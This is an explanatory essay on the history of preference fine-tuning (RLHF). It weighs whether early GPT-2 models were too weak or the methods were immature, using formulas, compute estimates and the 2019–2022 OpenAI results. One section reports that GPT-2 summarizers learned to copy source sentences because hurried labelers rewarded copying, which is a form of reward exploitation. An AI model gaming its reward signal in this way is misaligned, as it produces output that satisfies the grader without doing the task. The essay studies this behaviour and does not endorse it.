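# Did preference fine-tuning of language models have to wait for GPT-3-scale models?

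## How preference fine-tuning works and what counts as a payoff

Preference fine-tuning further trains a language model on people's judgments of which of several outputs is best. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of chat assistants use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests.

Three papers from the AI company OpenAI were milestones in the early history of preference fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a model called GPT-2, with mixed results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported clear gains on a single task, summarization. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters.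 Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. People preferred the tuned model's answers to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

One explanation for the three-year wait is that the earlier models were too weak to benefit. The other is that nobody had yet worked out the labels, data and training methods. Both are claims about how the method works, so that comes first.

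### From base model to policy

Preference fine-tuning starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. OpenAI trained GPT-2, for example, only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that such training is enough for a model to begin answering questions about a document. But a likely continuation may not be a helpful reply. A base model may follow a bare question with more questions, because web pages often list questions together.

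Ouyang and colleagues closed this gap in three steps. First, they hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the base model to imitate those answers. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs, mostly from SFT models, for each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number, the score of an answer.

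The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make answers that score better than expected more likely, while limiting how much each update can change it. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 of these rounds on about 31,000 prompts, with no new human labels.

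Preference fine-tuning uses a reward model because human judgments are scarce. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million rounds of PPO, but even for their summarization models they had only about 60,000 human judgments. They asked people to compare outputs because, in early trials, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. In their basic method for summarization, reinforcement learning started from GPT-2, without first training it on human demonstrations. By 2020, it started from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, so the method had changed as well as the models.

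### The two formulas

Take a prompt x, an answer y₁ that a labeler preferred and an answer y₂ that the labeler rejected. Writing r(x, y) for the reward model's score, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability that people will choose the first answer. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the push is strongest when the model had scored the rejected answer much higher. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four outputs, and calculated the predicted probability of the chosen one by dividing its e^r by the sum of e^r over all four.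 With two outputs, this reduces to the formula above.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. A reward model trained this way therefore has no built-in score that means "good enough". This is why Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

During reinforcement learning the policy does not maximize r alone. It maximizes the penalized reward

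R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the policy, ρ(y|x) its probability under a frozen copy of the model from which the policy started, and β the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, in units called nats, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

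Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. Suppose answer A scores 1.5, but training has made it 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 0.2 and R is 1.3. Answer B scores 1.4 and its probability has not changed, so it has no penalty and its R is 1.4, higher than A's.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward scores are meaningful. In the 2019 style tasks, labelers judged style, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

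The formula also shows precisely how a base model can be too weak. The policy that maximizes the average of R gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β). Ziegler and colleagues computed this optimum for a small GPT-2 with an artificial reward, as a check on PPO. Ideal tuning therefore reweights what the starting model could already write. Suppose β is 0.2, one good answer scores 1, and all others score 0. If the starting model writes the good answer one time in a hundred, the optimal policy writes it 60% of the time, but if the starting model writes it one time in a million, the optimal policy writes it only about 0.015% of the time.

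A smaller β would raise that ceiling in theory, but PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. A one-in-a-million answer would appear about once in four runs of 256,000 rounds, unless earlier updates had already made it more likely. How often this is a problem depends on the task. Even a very small model writes cheerful sentences fairly often, but it is much less likely to answer an unusual request correctly.

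### What "GPT-3 scale" can mean

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and in several sizes. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), describes eight models, from 125 million parameters up, and reserves the plain name "GPT-3" for the largest. The table lists the most relevant sizes. Pretraining compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the base model.

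| Base model | Parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Preference fine-tuning in the three papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 124 million | no official total | unknown | 2019, artificial reward |
| GPT-2, large | 774 million | no official total | unknown | 2019, human labels |
| GPT-2, full | 1.5 billion | no official total | unknown | none |
| GPT-3 family, 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2020 and 2022 |
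| GPT-3 family, 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2020, and 2022 (listed as 6B) |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2022 |

The compute figures use a rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out the corrections.

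"GPT-3 scale" could mean 175 billion parameters, membership in the GPT-3 family, or a level of pretraining compute. On the first reading, any success with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy is strong evidence against the need to wait, unless the small model depended on a large one in some other way. On the second, the 1.3-billion-parameter model is itself GPT-3 scale, with the family's newer and broader training text, so its success is much weaker evidence. On the third, parameter counts can be badly misleading. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training data, lists Qwen3-1.7B, a small recent model trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more compute than GPT-3 used, in a model with about a hundredth of the parameters. Success in tuning a small model of this kind is weak evidence of what a small model of 2019 could have done.

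The full GPT-2 is awkward to compare with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which is slightly smaller but which OpenAI trained on far more distinct text. The data mixture Brown and colleagues describe works out to roughly 240 billion distinct tokens. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, estimated 28 billion for GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text.

It is unclear whether the full GPT-2 or the newer model took more compute, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-2 on the same text many times. With a single pass over 28 billion tokens, GPT-2 would have used about a ninth of the newer model's compute. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, estimates about 42 passes, a number he calls shaky. With that many passes over the 28 billion tokens, GPT-2 would have used more than four times the newer model's compute.

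Increased model size is a poor description of what changed between 2019 and 2020. The smallest policy of 2020 had 1.3 billion parameters, only 1.7 times the 774 million in the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues tuned on human labels. GPT-3 has about 135 times as many parameters as that 2020 policy. If preference fine-tuning worked at 1.3 billion parameters and not at 774 million, the variety of the training text is at least as plausible an explanation as size.

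### Relative and absolute payoff

Labelers preferred the 2019 summarizers to models trained only on example summaries, but the summarizers did not beat a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. That counts as a payoff if the goal was to improve on training with examples alone, but not if the goal was to beat simple copying.

A *relative* payoff means that the tuned model beats the same model without preference tuning. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's output to that of a named baseline, with 50% meaning no difference. A win rate against an SFT model of the same size measures what the comparison data and reinforcement learning add, while a win rate against the untuned base model also includes the effect of the demonstrations.

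An *absolute* payoff means that the output is good enough to use. A win rate can't establish this, since a model can win nine in ten comparisons against a useless baseline and still be useless. Reward scores can't either, because the reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores. Researchers therefore also ask labelers to rate outputs on a fixed scale. Labelers gave the top mark of 7 to 45% of the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger tuned model, and to 23% of the human-written ones. These ratings are still only a proxy for usefulness because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, their labelers had not written the prompts and could misread what the customer wanted. Any gain must also be weighed against the alignment tax, the loss of performance on other tasks that the tuning causes.

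A researcher can conclude from a clear relative gain in a weak model that the method works and deserves more effort. But a company deciding whether to release a product needs an absolute gain, which could come years later.

### Three claims about scale

"It had to wait for scale" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The **threshold** claim is that preference fine-tuning brings little or nothing below some model size or capability. This is easy to test for relative payoff, since one solid gain in a small model shows that the threshold is below that model, at least for that task. The claim is much easier to defend for absolute payoff, because a small model may improve a great deal and still not be useful.

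If **the gain rises steadily with size**, every model benefits and larger ones benefit more, so early work would have helped, but less. Testing this requires comparing models of several sizes, each with its own untuned version. Comparing them all with one fixed baseline can be misleading. For example, if tuning raises a small model's win rate against that baseline from 20% to 40% and a large one's from 45% to 65%, the large model ends up well ahead, but tuning added 20 points to each. In log-odds, the scale reward models use for preferences, the small model gained slightly more (0.98 against 0.82).

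A small model may benefit fully from preference fine-tuning but still depend indirectly on a large model for the users, the prompts or the reward model. The 2022 work partly fits this description. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Customers of OpenAI's commercial service supplied 80% of the prompts behind the reward model's training data and all of the prompts for the reinforcement learning. The customers had typed these prompts into earlier versions of the same system, which were trained on demonstrations.

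It is less clear how strict the dependence was. Contractors wrote the prompts that got the project started, because users of the ordinary GPT-3 seldom submitted instructions, and a team without customers could have paid contractors to write more. The 2020 summarization work took its posts from Reddit and trained its 1.3-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size.

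## Two explanations for the delay: weak models or missing methods

People who worked on preference fine-tuning at OpenAI disagree about why it took so long to succeed. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2019 and 2020 papers who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, says the early models were too weak. His view implies that better labels in 2019 would have helped GPT-2 little. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the creation of ChatGPT and co-wrote the 2022 paper, thinks a few people with today's knowledge could have built something comparable years earlier. That would mean researchers mainly lacked knowledge of which data to collect and how to use it.

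### The case that the models were too weak

Amodei made his claim in *Building Anthropic*, a 2024 conversation in which Anthropic's co-founders looked back on their time at OpenAI. One of them had just recalled a worry from that time that powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people. Language models were attractive because they would have to absorb a lot of implicit human knowledge. Amodei then added that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

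Chris Olah, another co-founder, added that the scaling work belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, which thought that forecasting AI trends would help others take the team and safety seriously. So RLHF was probably an important reason for building larger models, but not the only one.

Amodei was close to the experiments, and his remark is good evidence of what he believed but weaker evidence that he was right. He made it about five years later, while at a company that justifies training large models partly on safety grounds, and he connected the remark to that justification himself. He also did not specify a model size or a task, or say whether the earlier models gained nothing from tuning or too little to be useful.

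Another problem with using the history as a test is that researchers may have responded to disappointing results by training larger models, without putting the same effort into getting more out of small ones. If so, success would have come with the larger models whether the obstacle was weak models or missing methods.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of all three OpenAI papers, also gives some evidence that the models were too weak. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that he and Alec Radford tried the idea in 2017 on an LSTM, a type of network that preceded the transformer design used in GPT-2, and that the results were too poor to justify a larger attempt. In the discussion under the post, he said he had expected more elaborate methods, in which AI systems debate a question or break it into parts for a human judge, to start giving interesting results with models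 the size of Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model. He was off by about two orders of magnitude. That forecast concerned methods that build on RLHF, not RLHF itself, but Christiano had every reason to want early results and still found that the models were not ready.

Another argument is that stronger models make simpler methods sufficient. Anthropic's constitutional AI trains a model partly on its own judgments of whether its answers follow a written list of principles. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalled in the same conversation that the first versions were quite complicated. The team gradually cut them down to little more than a prompt that relied on the model's skill at multiple-choice questions. Amodei thinks, and said Kaplan agrees, that once a model has suitable data and a clear target, researchers can get the training to work by adjusting enough of the details. On this account, researchers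 would work out the methods quickly once they had a model worth tuning.

### What reinforcement learning can draw out of a model

The formula for the ideal policy, ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β), gives a precise mechanism for Amodei's claim. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the odds of answers that the starting model could already write, and the rarer an answer was, the larger the penalty for making it common.

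Take some behavior, such as answering a question instead of continuing it, and let p be the total probability of all the answers that show it. The cheapest policy that always shows the behavior drops every other answer and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/p, so that they sum to 1. The logarithm in the KL penalty is then the same for every answer the policy writes:

log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) = ln(1/p) = −ln p.

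Making the behavior certain therefore requires a divergence of at least −ln p nats from the starting model. Any other policy that always shows the behavior diverges by this amount plus its divergence from the policy that achieves the minimum.

If the starting model shows a behavior in one answer out of 100, making it show that behavior in every answer requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the starting model. For a behavior that appears in one answer out of a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats, only three times as large for a behavior 10,000 times rarer. Raising the one-in-a-million behavior to half of all answers requires about 6.2 nats.

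If the developers allow 10 nats, the rarest behavior they can make certain has a prior probability of e^(−10), or about 4.5 in 100,000. Over the 2 million rounds that Ziegler and colleagues ran, a behavior that rare would appear about 90 times even if the policy never changed. That would probably give PPO enough examples to reinforce, so the penalty, rather than a shortage of samples, sets the limit here.

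With a weaker penalty, the number of samples becomes the limit. Ouyang and colleagues set no fixed cap on KL divergence, and at their penalty weight of 0.02, a divergence of 13.8 nats lowers the reward by only 0.28 points, which a good answer could easily make up for. But a one-in-a-million behavior would probably never appear in their 256,000 rounds.

This explains how a modest difference between two models can look like a threshold. Suppose a good answer depends on ten choices, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It writes a good answer about once in 1,000 attempts, and training it to always write one requires a shift of 6.9 nats. A weaker model that gets each choice right a quarter of the time writes a good answer about once in a million attempts, and needs a shift of 13.9 nats. If training is limited to a shift of 10 nats, the stronger model can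 get there and the weaker one can't. Real choices are not independent, so we can't use this example to predict where a threshold would be. But it makes a threshold plausible for tasks with many parts, and much less plausible for a task like writing cheerful sentences.

I have so far assumed that the reward model recognizes a good answer.

If the reward model gives the same score to an accurate summary and a fluent but wrong one, the factor e^(r/β) is the same for both, and ideal tuning leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the wrong summary was 100 times as likely as the accurate one before tuning, it still is afterward. A larger reward model may score the two differently, but so may one of the same size trained on more carefully labeled data. Evidence of a poor reward model therefore fits both explanations. A sensible KL budget also depends on the reward model's accuracy, because developers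 can let the policy move further from the original model when they can trust the scores.

Supervised fine-tuning offers a way around a weak base model, because ρ can be the fine-tuned model instead. The model then doesn't have to find good answers by chance first. If demonstrations raise the probability of a behavior from one in a million to one in 100, reinforcement learning has to move the model only 4.6 nats from its starting point instead of 13.8. Ziegler and colleagues' basic summarization method skipped this step. A model could therefore seem too weak for RLHF partly because reinforcement learning started from the wrong place. Demonstrations probably have limits too, since a small model can learn the form of a good answer more easily than the knowledge and reasoning behind it.

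### The case that the methods were missing

Schulman gave his estimate in a December 2025 interview with Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, an online summary of the interview, he thought that a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay's separate profile of him words the remark differently but also includes the condition of full hindsight. Schulman pointed to nanoGPT, a compact program that one person wrote for training GPT-style models and that runs on a single machine.

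That condition matters a lot because full hindsight would include the choice of model design and training text as well as the fine-tuning data, and it would spare the team every failed experiment. The TeamDay summary goes further than the remark when it concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not compute or team size. nanoGPT is evidence that the code can be short, but not that a single machine from 2019 could have trained a model as good as GPT-3.5.

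The claim is most plausible if well-chosen fine-tuning data can make up for a much smaller model. Schulman discussed this trade-off with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said that with enough data, developers might get a weaker model to do almost anything, but they might have to put a lot of effort into each domain or skill. A stronger model, he said, might do the right thing with no training data at all.

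Schulman recalled that during early work on ChatGPT, the model's replies would include false claims that it had sent an email or could call an Uber. The team wrote only about 30 examples, as he remembered it, in which the assistant explained that it lacked such an ability. These corrected the behavior, even for abilities that the examples did not cover. He also said that a model fine-tuned only on English usually behaves well in other languages.

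On this account, a team with a weak model can use labeled data to train behavior that a stronger model would show without it. The amount of data needed is manageable for a single task such as summarization. It is much larger for a general assistant, because people ask for thousands of different things and the weak model generalizes poorly from one to the next. Schulman's two interviews are compatible, but together they make the methods explanation look stronger for narrow tools than for ChatGPT.

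Christiano's recollections also support the missing-methods explanation. The OpenAI team that began this work in 2018 had to build much of its own software for training and handling large language models, while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. The resulting delay was unrelated to the models' ability.

In the discussion of his post, Christiano went further and questioned whether ChatGPT owed much to RLHF at all. A critic had argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He had seen comparisons between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, and he considered the difference real but modest. He gave more weight to other causes:

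- OpenAI trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the person using it, whereas it had built the earlier models for developers.
- Far more people could easily try it.
- Most people had not noticed how good GPT-3 was, or how much models had improved since.

The critic disagreed, because he thought good dialogues would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said, for instance on controversial subjects. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly after its release in early 2023 and which another commenter guessed had been trained without RLHF. If that guess is right, supervised training was a poor substitute for RLHF in a public product, though a single product can fail for many reasons. A further reply in the thread was that average scores on ordinary test questions are weak evidence of how a model behaves when users deliberately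 provoke it. That is a good reason not to rely too much on the modest difference between the two davinci models.

Christiano's claim is about the public effect of releasing ChatGPT, and it assumes a model as capable as GPT-3.5. If he is right, a team in 2019 could have skipped comparisons and reward models and paid people to write dialogues instead, so the missing method would be simpler. It doesn't follow that GPT-2 would have made a good assistant after the same training. Christiano thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

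### What 2019 hardware could train

Schulman's estimate also requires a base model that a small team could have afforded. The V100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, is a reasonable yardstick. If each chip sustains 40 trillion operations a second, about a third of its theoretical peak, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a day.

Pretraining a model with about 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 680 V100-days. The table applies the same calculation to larger models and assumes that chips lose no speed when many work together.

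| Base model, 300 billion tokens | Operations | V100-days | Time on 8 V100s | Time on 1,000 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 680 | 12 weeks | 16 hours |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² | 3,500 | 14 months | 3.5 days |
| 175 billion parameters | 3.15 × 10²³ | 91,000 | 31 years | 3 months |

At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the smallest run would cost about $49,000 and the largest about $6.6 million. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, since a team with less efficient software might get only 20 teraflop/s. They also cover only a single successful run, and a team without hindsight would have paid for many others.

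Fine-tuning adds little computation to pretraining. If each of 256,000 PPO rounds involved 1,000 tokens, the policy would process 256 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 300 billion in pretraining. Several models have to process each token, and generating text is slower than training on it, but the total would still be comparatively small. Labeling did not depend on new hardware either, so OpenAI could have hired 40 contractors to do it in 2019.

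So even a fairly small group could have afforded a 1.3-billion-parameter model, tuned on demonstrations and comparisons, in 2019. OpenAI may have used more computation than this to train GPT-2. Even if GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text held only about 10 billion tokens, at four bytes each, Thomas's shaky estimate of 42 passes over the text would imply about 1.6 times as much computation. If a 1.3-billion-parameter model was good enough, the price of chips does not explain the wait.

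Reaching GPT-3.5 level is much harder. Eight V100s running for half a year provide about 5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly twice what the 1.3-billion-parameter run used but only a sixtieth of what GPT-3 used. Switching to a recent small model would not be enough by itself, since a heavily trained one like Qwen3-1.7B would have needed about 107,000 V100-days to train.

Whether this claim challenges Amodei's view depends on how much hardware the "few people" had. With 1,000 V100s, a few researchers could have trained a model with GPT-3's parameters and token count in about three months, at least on paper. That version of the claim is quite plausible, but it still requires a GPT-3-scale model. If they had only one machine, they would have needed methods that got many times more ability out of each operation. That version would seriously challenge his view, but nanoGPT alone does not establish it.

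### What each explanation predicts

Between 2019 and 2022, the OpenAI teams changed their models and methods together, so a better result in a later paper fits either explanation. Comparisons that hold either the model or the method fixed are more informative.

| Evidence | If the models were too weak | If the methods were missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 in 2019 | Gains in style, which GPT-2 can already vary, but little on summarization even with good labels | Failures on summarization that trace back to labels or training choices |
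| Summarization in 2020 | Larger models gain much more from the same labels | Better labels and training produce most of the gain in a model not much larger than GPT-2 |
| The 1.3-billion-parameter model of 2022 | It wins only on easy requests, or with essential help from larger models | It wins because of its demonstrations and comparisons, which a 2019 team could have collected |
| The same tuning at several sizes | Little or no gain below some size, compared with the untuned model of that size | A clear gain at every size |
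| Later methods on small models | Small gains unless the base model has had far more pretraining | Large gains even on base models of 2019 quality |

If the trade-off that Schulman described to Patel holds, both explanations are partly right. Small models would gain from preference fine-tuning, but they would need more labels for each task, and those labels would help less on new tasks. Preference fine-tuning would then become worthwhile for narrow uses years before it did for general assistants, and there would be no single model size at which it began to work.

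The disappointing summaries of 2019 are poor evidence on their own, because either explanation would account for them. A much better test would be to tune the original pretrained GPT-2 with the best later methods. A solid gain on a task would show that tuning for that task did not require a stronger model. If tuning still failed with careful labels, a good reward model and initial supervised fine-tuning, that would be far stronger evidence that the models were too weak than Amodei's recollection is.

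## What GPT-2 gained from human preferences in 2019

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used human preferences to fine-tune GPT-2 for two kinds of task. The summaries were disappointing, but the gain was large when the model continued stories in a cheerful or descriptive style.

Both the policy and the reward model started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Labelers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, picked the best of four outputs. The main models used 5,000 of these choices for each style task and 60,000 for each summarization task.

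### A clear gain in style

In the style tasks, GPT-2 continued excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a large collection of books. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, or about a sentence or two. Labelers picked the most positive and happy continuation for one task and the most vividly descriptive for the other. Before reinforcement learning, the team had trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus to adapt it to this kind of text.

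Labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% of the time for descriptiveness. Each figure comes from 1,024 excerpts, and a majority vote of three labelers decided each comparison. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The untuned model continued with routine dialogue, such as an offer of help. In one of the tuned model's continuations, the constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them.

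Increasing the number of human choices used for training from 5,000 to 20,000 did not help. The models trained on 20,000 beat those trained on 5,000 52% of the time for sentiment and 53% for descriptiveness, and chance could produce gaps that small. Results got worse only below 5,000. One likely reason is that GPT-2 had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model trained only to predict text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples.

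Training on human labels worked better than training on an automatic substitute. The team trained another version of the policy against a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews, and labelers preferred the version trained on human choices 77% of the time.

Even the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, could learn from comparisons. In one trial, the Amazon classifier replaced the human labeler and always picked the continuation it scored highest. After training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the model scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

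The style results show a relative improvement in a model that predated the GPT-3 family and had less than a two-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so preference fine-tuning in general can't require a model of that scale. The labelers who judged the final models came from the same pool as those who had trained them, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous", because a model can learn the quirks of its judges. This matters less for style, since any reader can see whether a sentence is cheerful.

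But the task was very narrow. GPT-2 only had to write a 24-token continuation, with no question to answer and almost no facts to get right. It could also write cheerful sentences easily before tuning. The absolute benefit was small too, because there was little demand for a program that continues a passage from a novel with one cheerful sentence.

### Summaries that were mostly copies

The summarization tasks used two public datasets. TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", contains Reddit posts with summaries by the people who posted them. CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles with reference summaries. GPT-2 took up to 500 tokens of input and generated summaries of up to 75 tokens. The main models had no supervised fine-tuning.

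The table gives the win rates of the model trained on 60,000 choices, again from 1,024 texts per comparison.

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 after supervised and then preference fine-tuning | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

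These gains over the untuned model are even larger than the gains in style. But the GPT-2 summarizer beat human writers 96% of the time, which is suspiciously often, and the authors called this result worrisome.

The explanation was that the tuned model copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. The untuned model had done so about 4% and 8% of the time, according to OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

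The tuned model copied the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a filler word like "hi" or "okay". The untuned model skipped these openings too, so Ziegler and colleagues could not tell whether the reward model did anything smarter than reward copying.

During training, the team kept collecting labels on the policy's newest outputs and retraining the reward model on them. They compared this *online* method with an *offline* one, in which labelers saw only outputs from the original GPT-2. On TL;DR, labelers preferred the online model 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. The table gives 65% for CNN/Daily Mail.

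Either figure favors online labeling, but single training runs are unreliable evidence. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. With 1,024 posts, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so labelers really did prefer the model trained on fewer labels. Extra labels should not make a model worse, so the likely causes are luck in training and uneven label quality, which could also affect the online comparison.

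### Copying as the safe choice for a weak model

GPT-2's poor paraphrasing is the best evidence in the experiment that the model was too weak. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each of four models and counted a summary as accurate only if the source supported every statement in it.

| Model | Sentences copied (TL;DR, CNN/Daily Mail) | Accurate on TL;DR | Accurate on CNN/Daily Mail |
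|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4%, 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3%, 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then preferences | 6%, 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 71%, 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased often introduced false statements by swapping names or merging sentences. For a model that paraphrases this badly, copying is safer because a sentence taken whole from an article usually stays true, so labelers who cared about accuracy were right to reward it. The untuned model already copied occasionally, and its copies were accurate, so reinforcement learning could make an existing behavior more frequent.

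Supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries taught GPT-2 to imitate their form, but most of its summaries of Reddit posts still contained something false, even after preference fine-tuning.

Other summarizers of the time had similar trouble. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of summarizer on a reward learned from human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 3, people gave an average of 2.52 to summaries made of copied sentences and 2.20 to summaries that rephrased them. The two tests used different articles and different numbers of raters, so the gap is only suggestive. One summary also said that the boxer Mayweather had promised to be on time, when the article said that he had been late for a workout and that his opponent Pacquiao had made the promise.

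### Copying as a shortcut for hurried labelers

Labelers had instructions to look for summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own, and to mark down information that was not in the source. The instructions didn't mention copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true. OpenAI concluded that labelers could work very quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

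This explains why labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/Daily Mail. GPT-2's weakness can't explain that preference, because no model wrote either text. The authors disagreed with the labelers and thought the human summaries were accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

The labelers' preference is easier to defend on TL;DR than on news articles, because Reddit users do not always take their summaries seriously. One of the paper's randomly chosen examples is a long, emotional post about a musician, and its reference summary is "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could prefer three real sentences to that without being lazy.

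The labelers' choices were also noisy. When two authors picked the best of four outputs, they agreed about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The main text reports that labelers and authors agreed 46% of the time on TL;DR, but a table in the appendix gives 38% and lists 46% as the labelers' agreement with each other. By either figure, labelers agreed with authors much less often than authors agreed with each other.

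Online labeling made this worse. Labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write the text labelers liked least, still in natural English. Because labelers had been told to reject sexually explicit continuations, the model soon wrote only those, and the team, asleep at the time, didn't notice until the run was over.

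Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor. Amodei, a co-author, recalled a different cause in 2024. He may have believed both, since a paper about one experiment need not include everything its authors think about the field. Still, the 2019 diagnosis favors missing methods as the explanation.

### How far the experiment can separate the two

GPT-2's copying is weak evidence that the model was too small. The labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries people had written, and even a much stronger model would at best have written summaries like a competent person's. If OpenAI had trained a model the size of GPT-3 on the same poor labels, it would probably have learned to copy too.

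Good labels alone might not have fixed the problem. GPT-2 would also have had to write accurate paraphrases at least some of the time, and the reward model would have had to recognize them.

The first condition seems to hold. After supervised fine-tuning, 8 of 30 TL;DR summaries and 19 of 30 news summaries were accurate, so reinforcement learning had some accurate summaries to reinforce. If accuracy were equally likely on every text, making it certain would take a KL divergence of −ln(8/30), or 1.3 nats, on TL;DR and about 0.5 nats on news. Both are small compared with the 10 nats that the team allowed in the sentiment task. The true figures are higher because some texts are harder than others, and GPT-2 may almost never have summarized the hardest ones accurately. These figures also cover only accuracy, and an accurate summary can still miss the point.

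Yet preference fine-tuning barely raised accuracy. The counts went from 8 to 11 and from 19 to 20, each out of 30 texts, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. The policy already often wrote accurate paraphrases, but training failed to favor them. This suggests that the reward model did not score true paraphrases much higher than false ones.

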